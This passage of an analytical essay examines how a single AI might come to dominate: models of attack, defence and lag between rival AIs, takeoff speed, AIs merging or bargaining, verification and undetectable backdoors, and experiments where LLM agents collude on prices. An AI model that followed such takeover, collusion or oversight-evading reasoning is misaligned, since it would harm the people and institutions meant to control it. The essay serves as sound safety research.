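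But their measure is a ratio, so "more incoherent" is easy to misread. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.10. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, because variance makes up 83% of its error instead of 75%, but its answers vary only a third as much. Whether an AI could carry out a long plan depends more on its total error than on the ratio, and total error was falling as models grew. Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks, as METR's estimate of sixteen hours shows.

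The study has other limits. The largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Every task with a bias score had a known right answer, so the experiments could not detect a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified, and they warn that badly specified goals could come to cause most of the errors of very capable models. They also suggest that we shouldn't expect AIs to behave as optimisers without considerable effort, because almost no systems of the same general kind as language models do. This point is weaker than it would be if developers chose systems at random, because they spend a great deal of money training models to pursue goals.

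In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their choices also fitted a single utility function better, as if they were assigning each outcome a value and picking the higher one.

*Incoherent Values* (2026) argues that this test is too easy, since a formula can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. It uses "ladders" of statements that differ only in degree, perhaps a slight, a moderate and a great improvement in someone's health. The higher a statement is on its ladder, the more often a coherent model should choose it over unrelated alternatives. Models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The smallest model scored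 58.2% with reasoning. Without reasoning, a larger model scored 54.1% and a still larger one scored 41.3%.

The finding that reasoning helps here is compatible with the other study, in which longer reasoning went with erratic mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving most models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors slightly less incoherent. The erratic mistakes came when a model happened to think for longer than it usually did on the same question. That may be a sign that it was already confused, as it often is with people.

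Developers are also training models to be consistent, for instance by rewarding the same behavior when only an irrelevant detail of a request changes. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that models' personas still drift during long conversations and long periods of independent work. The further a model has drifted from its usual persona, the more readily it complies with harmful requests. This drift is closer than random mistakes are to the problem the Palladium essay describes, because a part of a large system that had worked alone for months might develop different goals from the rest.

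Random mistakes are easier to deal with. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 removed about 97% of it, but bias stayed the same. A superintelligence with many copies could likewise cancel much of its own noise by having them vote on important decisions, though they would have to vote before it acted, since many actions can't be undone. Voting wouldn't help if half the copies had drifted towards a different goal.

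## How large a lead would be enough

An AI that kept its goals and held together would still have to defeat its rivals before they could protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein question the common assumption that a fast takeoff would produce one winner and a slow one several. In their simplest model, the outcome depends on whether the leader can finish an attack before the next AI finishes a defence, and the speed of takeoff makes no difference.

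The draft doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, a short profile from the Center for AI Safety, lists it without a journal, next to another of his papers that was published in *AI & Society*. But anyone can check the mathematics by hand, and the assumptions are more doubtful than the mathematics.

### Attack, defence and lag

The model has two AIs that both seek power, and four lengths of time.

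| Time | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Takeoff time (TT) | How long an AI takes, once it exists, to start acting on its own and become able to attack or defend |
| Lag time (LT) | The gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's |
| Attack time (AT) | How long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack |
| Defence time (DT) | How long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence |

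An attack here is any action that permanently disempowers a rival AI that has no defence in place. Once an AI's defence is complete, attacks on that AI fail.

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can complete its attack after TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore ends up alone if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

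AT < LT + DT

The lead has to be longer than the time an attack takes minus the time a defence takes (AT − DT). If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the lead has to be longer than 27 days, whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. If a defence takes longer than an attack, any lead is enough, even an hour.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with guesses. They give each time an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value might be from the average, and assume the guesses follow a bell curve. Here are their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets.

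| Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability that the leader ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 1 |

In the first example, lag plus defence is shorter than the attack time by 12 on average. The standard deviation of that difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the leader wins only if the guesses are wrong in its favour by nearly three standard deviations. In the second example, lag plus defence is longer than the attack time by 57, which favours the leader.

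Both answers are close to certain because the guesses are so precise. People might know the lag between two companies fairly well, but they could hardly predict the length of an unprecedented attack to within a few days. If the averages in the first example stay the same but the standard deviations rise to 15 for the attack and 10 for the lag, the leader's chance rises from 0.3% to about 25%.

A rougher method only needs guesses about which times are longer. The leader is sure to win if either a defence or the lag lasts longer than an attack. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put 92% on at least one of these being true. Their probability that the leader ends up alone should then be at least 92%, because the leader might also win in some of the remaining cases.

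### What the model takes for granted

The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions.

1. The first AI either attacks or gets on with its other goals, and the second either defends or gets on with its other goals.
2. Both act as soon as they can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two of them.
5. An attack always works against an AI that hasn't finished its defence, and never works against one that has.
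6. They interact only once.
7. Each decides what to do without knowing what the other has decided.
8. They can't avoid the conflict by making a deal.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four of these and mostly leave the others for later work.

Takeoff time cancels out only if we assume that both AIs take equally long over it. If the leader needs 60 days and the follower needs 90, the extra 30 days help the leader as much as 30 more days of lag would. The follower could easily be slower, since it might have fewer chips or be the more careful of the two. Making an AI safe may slow it down or make it less capable, which people call the alignment tax, and a careful developer would need a longer head start to make up for it.

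A more serious problem is that, in the model, the follower can't begin its defence until its own takeoff is over, and it has no protection before then. In reality, security staff and older AI systems guard an unfinished AI in a company's data centre, and perhaps a government does too. They might not stop a superintelligence, but they were at work long before the race began. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein partly recognise this when they recommend that developers find and patch weaknesses in their systems in advance, which would give the AI a head start on its defence. If engineers finish the defence before takeoff, the leader's attack fails however long the lead is.

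### Whether the leader would attack

A leader that could win might still decide that attacking isn't worth the risk. In the next version of the model, each AI compares the expected value of its options. Suppose the leader values winning at W, attacking and failing at F, and not attacking at N, and believes that an attack would succeed with probability *p*. The attack could succeed because it is fast enough, or because the follower hasn't bothered to defend. The leader attacks if

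*p* × W + (1 − *p*) × F > N

which means that *p* has to be greater than (N − F)/(W − F).

Suppose the leader values winning at 100 (W), not attacking at 40 (N) and a failed attack at 30 (F). It then attacks whenever it thinks its chance of success is above about 14%. If retaliation would lower F to −100, it needs a chance above 70%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than the alternatives, because a surviving rival could get in the leader's way or attack later, and they expect failure to be only somewhat worse than not attacking. They therefore think the leader will usually attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as the loss of valuable trade. The follower will defend if it sees any chance of finishing in time, since a wasted defence is much less bad than permanent defeat.

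An AI with modest goals has less reason to attack. If sharing the world is worth 95 to it and the other values are as in the first case, it would attack only if it were at least 93% sure of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AIs modest goals, perhaps by making them care much less about the distant future.

Letting either AI attack or defend matters less. The follower's attack would succeed only if AT + LT < DT, so the follower starts at a disadvantage, and it has no defence against the leader while it prepares to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it will rarely attack. They also think the leader will rarely choose to defend, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. This second conclusion seems too quick, because they had just argued that failed attacks could lead to sanctions and retaliation. An AI that expected a long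 war after a failed attack would prefer a successful defence.

They also consider what happens if neither AI knows which one is ahead. An AI that might be behind should be less confident that its attack will work and more worried about being attacked, so they expect uncertainty to favour defence. This is right when the possible lead is short, but it may not hold when the lead is long. Suppose the gap is 10 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. Even the AI that is behind will have its defence ready on day 13, well before an attack on day 30, so defending is safe. But if the gap is six months, the AI that is behind can't finish its defence until about day 183, too late to stop an attack on day 30. An AI that doesn't know its position might then prefer to attack and hope that it is ahead.

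More rivals make it harder for one AI to end up alone. The leader has to satisfy the condition AT < LT + DT against every rival, and dividing its resources among several attacks slows each one. If it had an independent 90% chance against each rival, it would have a 73% chance of defeating three and a 35% chance of defeating ten. But the chances wouldn't really be independent, because companies use much of the same software, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one data centre may let it into the others. If all the rivals are equally hard to attack, the lead over the closest one matters most. Adding more projects also tends to shorten that lead, because new entrants fill the gaps between existing ones.

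### How long attacks and defences might take

The attack time in the model depends heavily on the kind of attack. An AI might break into a rival's computers within hours or days, while developing and spreading a biological weapon could take weeks or months. A leader three months ahead can therefore use only the faster methods, unless its rivals would take a long time to defend themselves.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that defence takes longer, mainly because of research on cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found.

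More effort can change the balance. If the attacker knows ten of the flaws and the defender has fixed 99, the attack has a 10% chance of working, and if the defender has fixed all 100, it has no chance. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued more generally in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Advanced AI would make searching for flaws much easier, which is a reason to expect the balance to move further towards defenders. But an AI company in a hurry writes a lot of new code, which brings new flaws.

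Military defences are at least as hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether AI would help attackers. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile shield. Others are less worried, and AI might even make some nuclear weapons easier to protect. A state that can retaliate from hidden submarines has in effect already completed one defence, and a leader would have to get around that defence before it could rule the state.

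The outcome also depends on how long attack and defence take compared with the lag, not only compared with each other, because both could become much shorter while the lag stays the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for limiting AIs' access to resources, using an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins by one unit. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence both take 50% longer, they take 150 and 75, and the follower finishes its defence 24 units before the attack is complete.

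The same calculation is less reassuring when AIs get faster. If attack and defence take only 10 and 5, the leader wins by 46. When both times are shorter, a smaller lead is enough to win, as long as attack still takes longer than defence. Limits on resources might also backfire if they slow the follower's development and so lengthen the lag.

### What the same lead is worth at different speeds

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of the takeoff matters, even if the lag between projects stays the same. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader takes nine months to reach what Bostrom called the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. It is then strongly superintelligent three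 months before its rival reaches the crossover point, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

In the simple model, it makes no difference how much more capable the attacker is, because an attack either beats the deadline or doesn't. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that the result would not hold if the chance of success depended on relative capability, which it probably does. A far more capable attacker should plan faster and get through more defences, so to predict what would happen we need to know both how long a lead is and how much more capable it makes the leader.

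If capability doubles at a constant rate, this is easy to calculate:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| One month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| One week | 20 | About 8,000 | 4.5 million billion |

A three-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if doubling takes three months, and about 8,000 times as capable if it takes a week. (The figure for a one-year lead with weekly doubling mainly shows that such growth couldn't last a year.)

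It isn't obvious what being 8,000 times as capable would mean. One measure is effective training compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that GPT-4 had roughly 100,000 to a million times as much as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. That is 17 to 20 doublings, and a factor of 8,000 is 13. By this measure, a three-month lead with weekly doublings would be most of the distance between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about law and science. A factor of 2 is one doubling, which a rival with a larger budget could make up by using more chips.

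The paper estimated that effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year in early 2025, or doubling about every three and a half months. With improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and prompting, the estimate was more than thirtyfold a year, or doubling about every two and a half months. At those rates, a three-month lead means having about twice as much effective compute.

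### When growth accelerates

If the lag is fixed and the doubling time is constant, the ratio between the leader and its followers stays the same, as in the earlier example of AIs that all double every three months. The ratio widens only if the doubling time gets shorter.

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the one after that three, and so on. The follower goes through the same stages three months later.

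| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

For a year and a half the two look almost equal, and then the leader pulls away within weeks, although its lead in time is still three months. If progress stops at 64 because the AIs have run out of easy improvements, the follower catches up three months later, so the leader has only those three months to use its advantage. Attack time therefore still matters in a very fast takeoff, and a brief but enormous advantage might be useless if the leader needed years to build an army or a power grid.

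Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same idea to national economies. If growth keeps accelerating for long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99% of the world's output. It could then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought concludes that the leader in AI could do this, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis sets aside possible intervention by other countries.

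In the example above, the ratio passes 99 to 1 only on the tenth doubling, which takes about 17 hours. Software might conceivably improve that fast for a short while, but factories and power stations couldn't. To reach 99%, an economy would need a longer lead or a more gradual acceleration lasting many doublings. Also, if software stopped improving first and industry then took many years to expand, countries a few months behind would have equally good AI for most of that expansion.

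The lag might also change. In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter expects leaks and spying to become much rarer once AIs do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, and maybe of months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Companies today learn a lot from one another's staff and publications, so losing these sources could lengthen the lag considerably. But a spy who stole a finished model would get all the research in it at once. That would wipe out much of the lead, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

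### How fast AI could improve itself

Acceleration of this kind could come from a software feedback loop, a form of recursive self-improvement that doesn't need more chips. Suppose a team of AI researchers takes a year to make its software twice as good, and the better software then does research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows down.

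*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Its evidence is that in several areas of software, doubling the research effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. But researchers made those gains while their computing power was also growing quickly. Some of the gains may have come from the larger experiments this allowed, and a loop that relied on software alone would have to proceed without that growth.

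If the loop does take off, learning algorithms could become far more efficient. The paper estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a human brain does by adulthood, and the brain is probably not the limit. In the paper's rapid scenario, better algorithms make training a billion times as efficient over a decade, an average of eightfold a year. At that average rate, a developer with a three-month lead in software would train models only about 1.7 times as efficiently as its nearest rival. But the paper warns that most of the growth could come in a short burst. If the whole billionfold gain came in one year, the same lead would make training about 180 times as efficient as the rival's.

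There are reasons to expect improvement cycles to be slower than early writers thought. They often imagined an AI that thought at the speed of a computer chip, taking billions of steps a second, and so could redesign itself in hours or even seconds. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or parts of words per second, because each word or part of a word takes an enormous number of calculations. Training a new frontier model has often taken three to six months. If each improvement requires a full training run, a developer with a three-month lead would be at most about one generation ahead.

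More computing also brings diminishing returns, because each equal reduction in a language model's prediction errors takes several times as much computing as the last. Chips, data centres and power stations take months or years to build, even if an AI designs them.

A feedback loop in which AI improves the training of AI can be slow, as one early example shows. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test algorithms. It sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced their total training time by 1%, or less than a day in a three-month training run.

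These arguments are weaker if AI can improve without retraining. People learn better ways of thinking without growing a new brain, and an AI could likewise develop new skills while in use or rewrite the software around it, which takes minutes to change. How much it could gain this way is unclear. The AIs doing the research are also getting better at long tasks, as METR's sixteen-hour estimate from May 2026 shows. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came out, the length of tasks AI could manage had been doubling roughly every seven months. Even at that pace, AI would reach tasks that take a month of full-time work in 2028. That would remove one of the clearer obstacles to a feedback loop, though completing such tasks half the time isn't the same as running a research programme.

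### Leads between developers so far

Public releases give a rough measure of how far apart AI developers have been. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took about a year to release models that clearly matched it. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests.

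R1 was also an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models matched the scores of the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Some of the difference may come from the change of method, but open models were not years behind.

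A three-month lead looks small or large depending on the calculation. At the growth rates of early 2025, it makes the leader about twice as capable as its closest rival, which doesn't seem enough to rule the world. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the same lead is ample if an attack takes a few days. The two calculations conflict because the model assumes that the leader has an attack certain to work against anyone still unprepared. A leader that is only twice as capable probably has no such attack, since the rival's slightly weaker AI can look for the same flaws and the rival's engineers are already fixing them. A three-month lead would be much more dangerous if capability started doubling every week.

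Release dates may also hide a longer lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. If every company waits equally long, the gaps between release dates roughly match the real leads. But a leader using its best model for AI research might keep that model private for much longer, and its real lead could then grow while the gap between public releases stayed the same.

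Gaps in test scores don't reliably measure gaps in power. The tests mostly cover skills such as mathematics and programming. Two models that get nearly every question right will have similar scores even if one is far more capable. A company with a slightly worse model but three times as many chips might also do more research than the leader.

A race that is close now may not stay close. In the example of accelerating growth, the leader was only 1.4 times as capable as its follower after eighteen months, but nearly nine times as capable less than six months later, even though the lag between them had not changed. The lag between two models is also known for certain only once the follower catches up, so if a company had begun to break away last month, these figures would not yet show it.

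## Whether many AIs would merge or act as one

The world could end up with a single superintelligence even if no AI gets far enough ahead to defeat its rivals, because the rivals might agree to combine. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* do this when they agree on a joint successor. An AI that expects to lose a war has an obvious reason to accept such an offer, and the likely winner would avoid the damage of fighting. Such a deal is difficult because each AI has to trust another with different goals.

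### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the cryptographer Wei Dai began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

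Dai thought AIs could merge without agency costs. Two AIs would build a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then give it all their information and property. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is really running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

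AIs that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, with a trusted third party confirming that each had done it. Dai noticed that this process might stop when two groups were left, since no third party would remain to vouch for either.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar route in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Two existing AIs that are hard to inspect could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. People would probably be left out of this deal too, because we couldn't design a trustworthy mind to propose and couldn't tell which of the AIs' proposals would cheat us.

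### What a joint successor would want

There is a mathematical reason to expect a weighted average. It comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved about the welfare of a society. Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected utility, and that the group as a whole does too. Suppose also that the group never ranks one option below another that is no better for anyone, and ranks it higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two AIs, A and B, this is

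U = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

where u_A and u_B are the AIs' utilities and w_A and w_B are their weights.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. A version for two AIs starts with a choice between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A and B both get a share | Neither gets anything |
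| Gamble 2 | Only A gets its share | Only B gets its share |

AIs A and B each have a 50% chance of getting their own share in either gamble. Neither prefers one gamble to the other, so the group can't either. If nobody getting anything is worth zero, then the value of giving both AIs their shares must equal the value of giving only A its share plus the value of giving only B its share.

The weights in the sum come from comparing A's share with everything A could want. If A's share has a utility of 0.6, A likes it exactly as much as a 60% chance of everything it wants. When B is unaffected, the group has to agree with A, so the group's value for A's share is always A's utility multiplied by the same number, w_A.

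Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, which AIs would presumably set by bargaining. It also doesn't show that AIs would want to merge. In a later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described two cases in which they would refuse.

Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the reachable universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values a smaller share. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they divide the universe equally. Suppose also that a merged AI would have an 80% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 78% chance if it pursued staples. If it gave both goals equal weight, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple-maker would refuse to merge. The staple-maker might accept a coin toss, but an AI that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a toss to the better option.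 Adjusting the weights could at most make it indifferent.

The two AIs could avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building a successor devoted to the winner's goal, but the loser would have to accept the result.

In Dai's other case, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to them, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Each would try its own, because its expected gain is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would try neither, because 0.45 × 3 is 1.35, which is less than 2. Both AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

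Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler found a modified condition under which a group's utilities and beliefs are both weighted averages of its members'. But averaging the beliefs spoils the merger here. The AIs could instead agree in advance to try both combinations. More generally, they could build a successor that gives more weight to whichever AI's predictions come true. Each AI should welcome this because it expects to be right.

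Dai concluded that AIs might merge into something that would be irrational under standard decision theory. His examples are a good reason not to assume that a merged AI would have one simple utility function. They are a much weaker reason to think AIs would stay separate, because in both examples a slightly more complicated agreement would satisfy the AIs.

### Why rivals usually prefer a deal

AIs that can't merge might still divide the world by agreement. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is so costly that some settlement should be better for both. In his model, A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. A can therefore expect *p* − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − c_B. If neither side likes gambling for its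 own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − c_A and *p* + c_B

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. Even if A were certain to win, B could offer it slightly more than 0.9 and both would be better off than if they fought. Superiority alone therefore doesn't explain why a leading AI would attack, because something must also prevent the two sides from making a deal.

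### What can block the deal

One obstacle is hidden information. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 and B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. A will insist on a share of at least 0.8, and B won't give up more than 0.6. Talking may not settle the disagreement, because each would gain from exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

A side can also lose an advantage by proving it has one. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Fearon argues that the Japanese couldn't have corrected Russia's overconfidence without revealing how they planned to fight. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's security would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

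The AIs may also agree about their strength but be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A has an 85% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 55% chance if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.75 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.35. A deal that kept both peaceful would have to give them at least 1.10 between them, but there is only 1 to divide. In general, no split can keep both sides from attacking if striking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning by more than their combined losses from fighting, c_A + c_B.

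Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself, since European states lived in peace for years with the same weapons they used in 1914. AIs might be in a worse position, because a cyberattack can begin without warning, whereas mobilising an army takes weeks and is hard to miss.

A shift in power can make promises worthless even when surprise brings no advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.8 from next year onwards. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 of everything from now on (0.7 minus the 0.1 lost by fighting). If B waits, A can later push it down to 0.1 of whatever remains. Even if A offers B everything this year, B does better by fighting unless this year is worth more than about 56% of everything from now on. A would promise to stay generous, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong.

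Shifting power seems the most serious obstacle to agreement between AIs, because their relative power might change within weeks during a fast takeoff. One solution is for the rising AI to give away some of what is making it stronger. Fearon notes that European states sometimes let their rivals gain territory to balance their own conquests, and an AI might similarly hand over chips. A merger would solve the problem more thoroughly, because it would fix how much weight the successor gave each AI's goals before the balance shifted. But the two AIs would have to design, test and build the successor while the declining AI was still strong.

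Finally, some goods are hard to divide, as with the paperclips and staples. Fearon takes this less seriously than the other obstacles, because rivals can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the underlying problem with such goods is again that promises can't be trusted. If A had a 70% chance of winning a war, both sides would be better off with a lottery that gave A the same chance of the prize, since a lottery destroys nothing. But they can't rely on one, because the loser could still go to war.

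### Whether AIs could check one another

Whether AIs would merge or act as one depends a lot on how well they could inspect each other, because better verification would make it harder to hide information and easier to trust promises. Before relying on a merger, an AI would want to know which program it was dealing with, what that program would do, and whether its partner had withheld information.

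AIs that supervised the construction of a new AI would know which program it is, but predicting what it will do is much harder. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's goals from the billions of numbers that define it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that changes its behaviour, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical test would find it. An AI that had watched every step of the training would be harder to cheat than one that received a finished model, which supports Dai's preference for building something new.

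But the AIs can't tell from watching the training what goals it will produce. To build a joint successor safely, two AIs would need to know how to give an AI the goals they intend, which is the alignment problem. If an AI can't reliably pass its own goals to a successor, it can't reliably pass on a compromise between two sets of goals either. Superintelligent systems might solve this problem, perhaps with designs that are easier to understand than today's networks. Early AIs that are only somewhat better than people may find mergers as risky as we would.

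The AIs could reduce the danger of hidden reserves by transferring their computers to the successor gradually. If each did so in a hundred equal steps, an AI that cheated at any step would gain only about one step's worth of computers. Once the successor held most of the resources, it could enforce the rest of the agreement. One of the old AIs might still hide a copy of its software, but large data centres are much harder to hide, and a copy with few chips would pose little threat to a successor that controlled nearly everything else.

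The AIs could avoid revealing their weaknesses to each other by having a neutral program examine both of them and report only whether they passed. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes cooperation between humans and many different AIs, describes a similar way for humans to regulate AI. Evaluators would confirm that a model met agreed standards without learning how it worked. According to the chapter, this would currently be too expensive to do on a large scale. The rivals would also have to trust whoever ran the neutral program.

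Even two AIs that trusted each other completely might not have time to finish merging. A third AI would see that they were becoming stronger than it, as they would by forming a coalition, and might attack before the merger was complete. Governments might do the same.

People could also refuse to let AIs merge, if they still controlled them. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. He saw this as a weakness of some approaches to safety, because controllable AIs might lose out to AIs that could combine freely. As long as people kept control, merging AIs would also require merging their owners' interests, which companies and governments have rarely managed with serious rivals.

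### Copies, relatives and independent rivals

All these obstacles are smaller for copies of the same model. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued that copies serving the same person could avoid nearly all the costs of conflicting values. They wouldn't need an explicit utility function or a treaty. Since a company run by copies could grow far larger than a human one, Dai thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete countries that didn't.

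Copies of an AI could still come into conflict if each cared about itself. Two copies that want to cure a disease have the same goal, but if each wants to avoid being switched off, their goals differ because each wants to protect a different copy.

Different models from one developer are an intermediate case. The developer usually trains them on similar data with similar methods, so they may end up with similar goals. It can also inspect all of them and turn them off. Competing developers keep their models secret from each other, so an AI built by one can't easily find out the goals of an AI built by another.

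*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), shows that a common origin can affect how models influence each other. The researchers gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. The researchers didn't see this effect between models with different base models. The experiment didn't involve cooperation, but it suggests that related models could influence each other through channels that people don't notice and that don't work between unrelated models.

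### How current agents behave

Experiments on today's models mostly use simple games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten-round games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it a single time. In another game, where both players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones, GPT-4 failed to adopt the simple solution of taking turns. It did better when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

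Models from different companies also seem to behave differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against each other and classic strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that each round would be the last and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves. Google's models exploited trusting opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's was the most forgiving. These results would be surprising if AIs generally tended to side with one another.

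Agents can still collude without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents act as competing sellers and set prices for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Collusion was easy here because each agent could see the other's price and respond to a cut in the next round. Dividing the world would involve many more issues and far fewer chances to retaliate.

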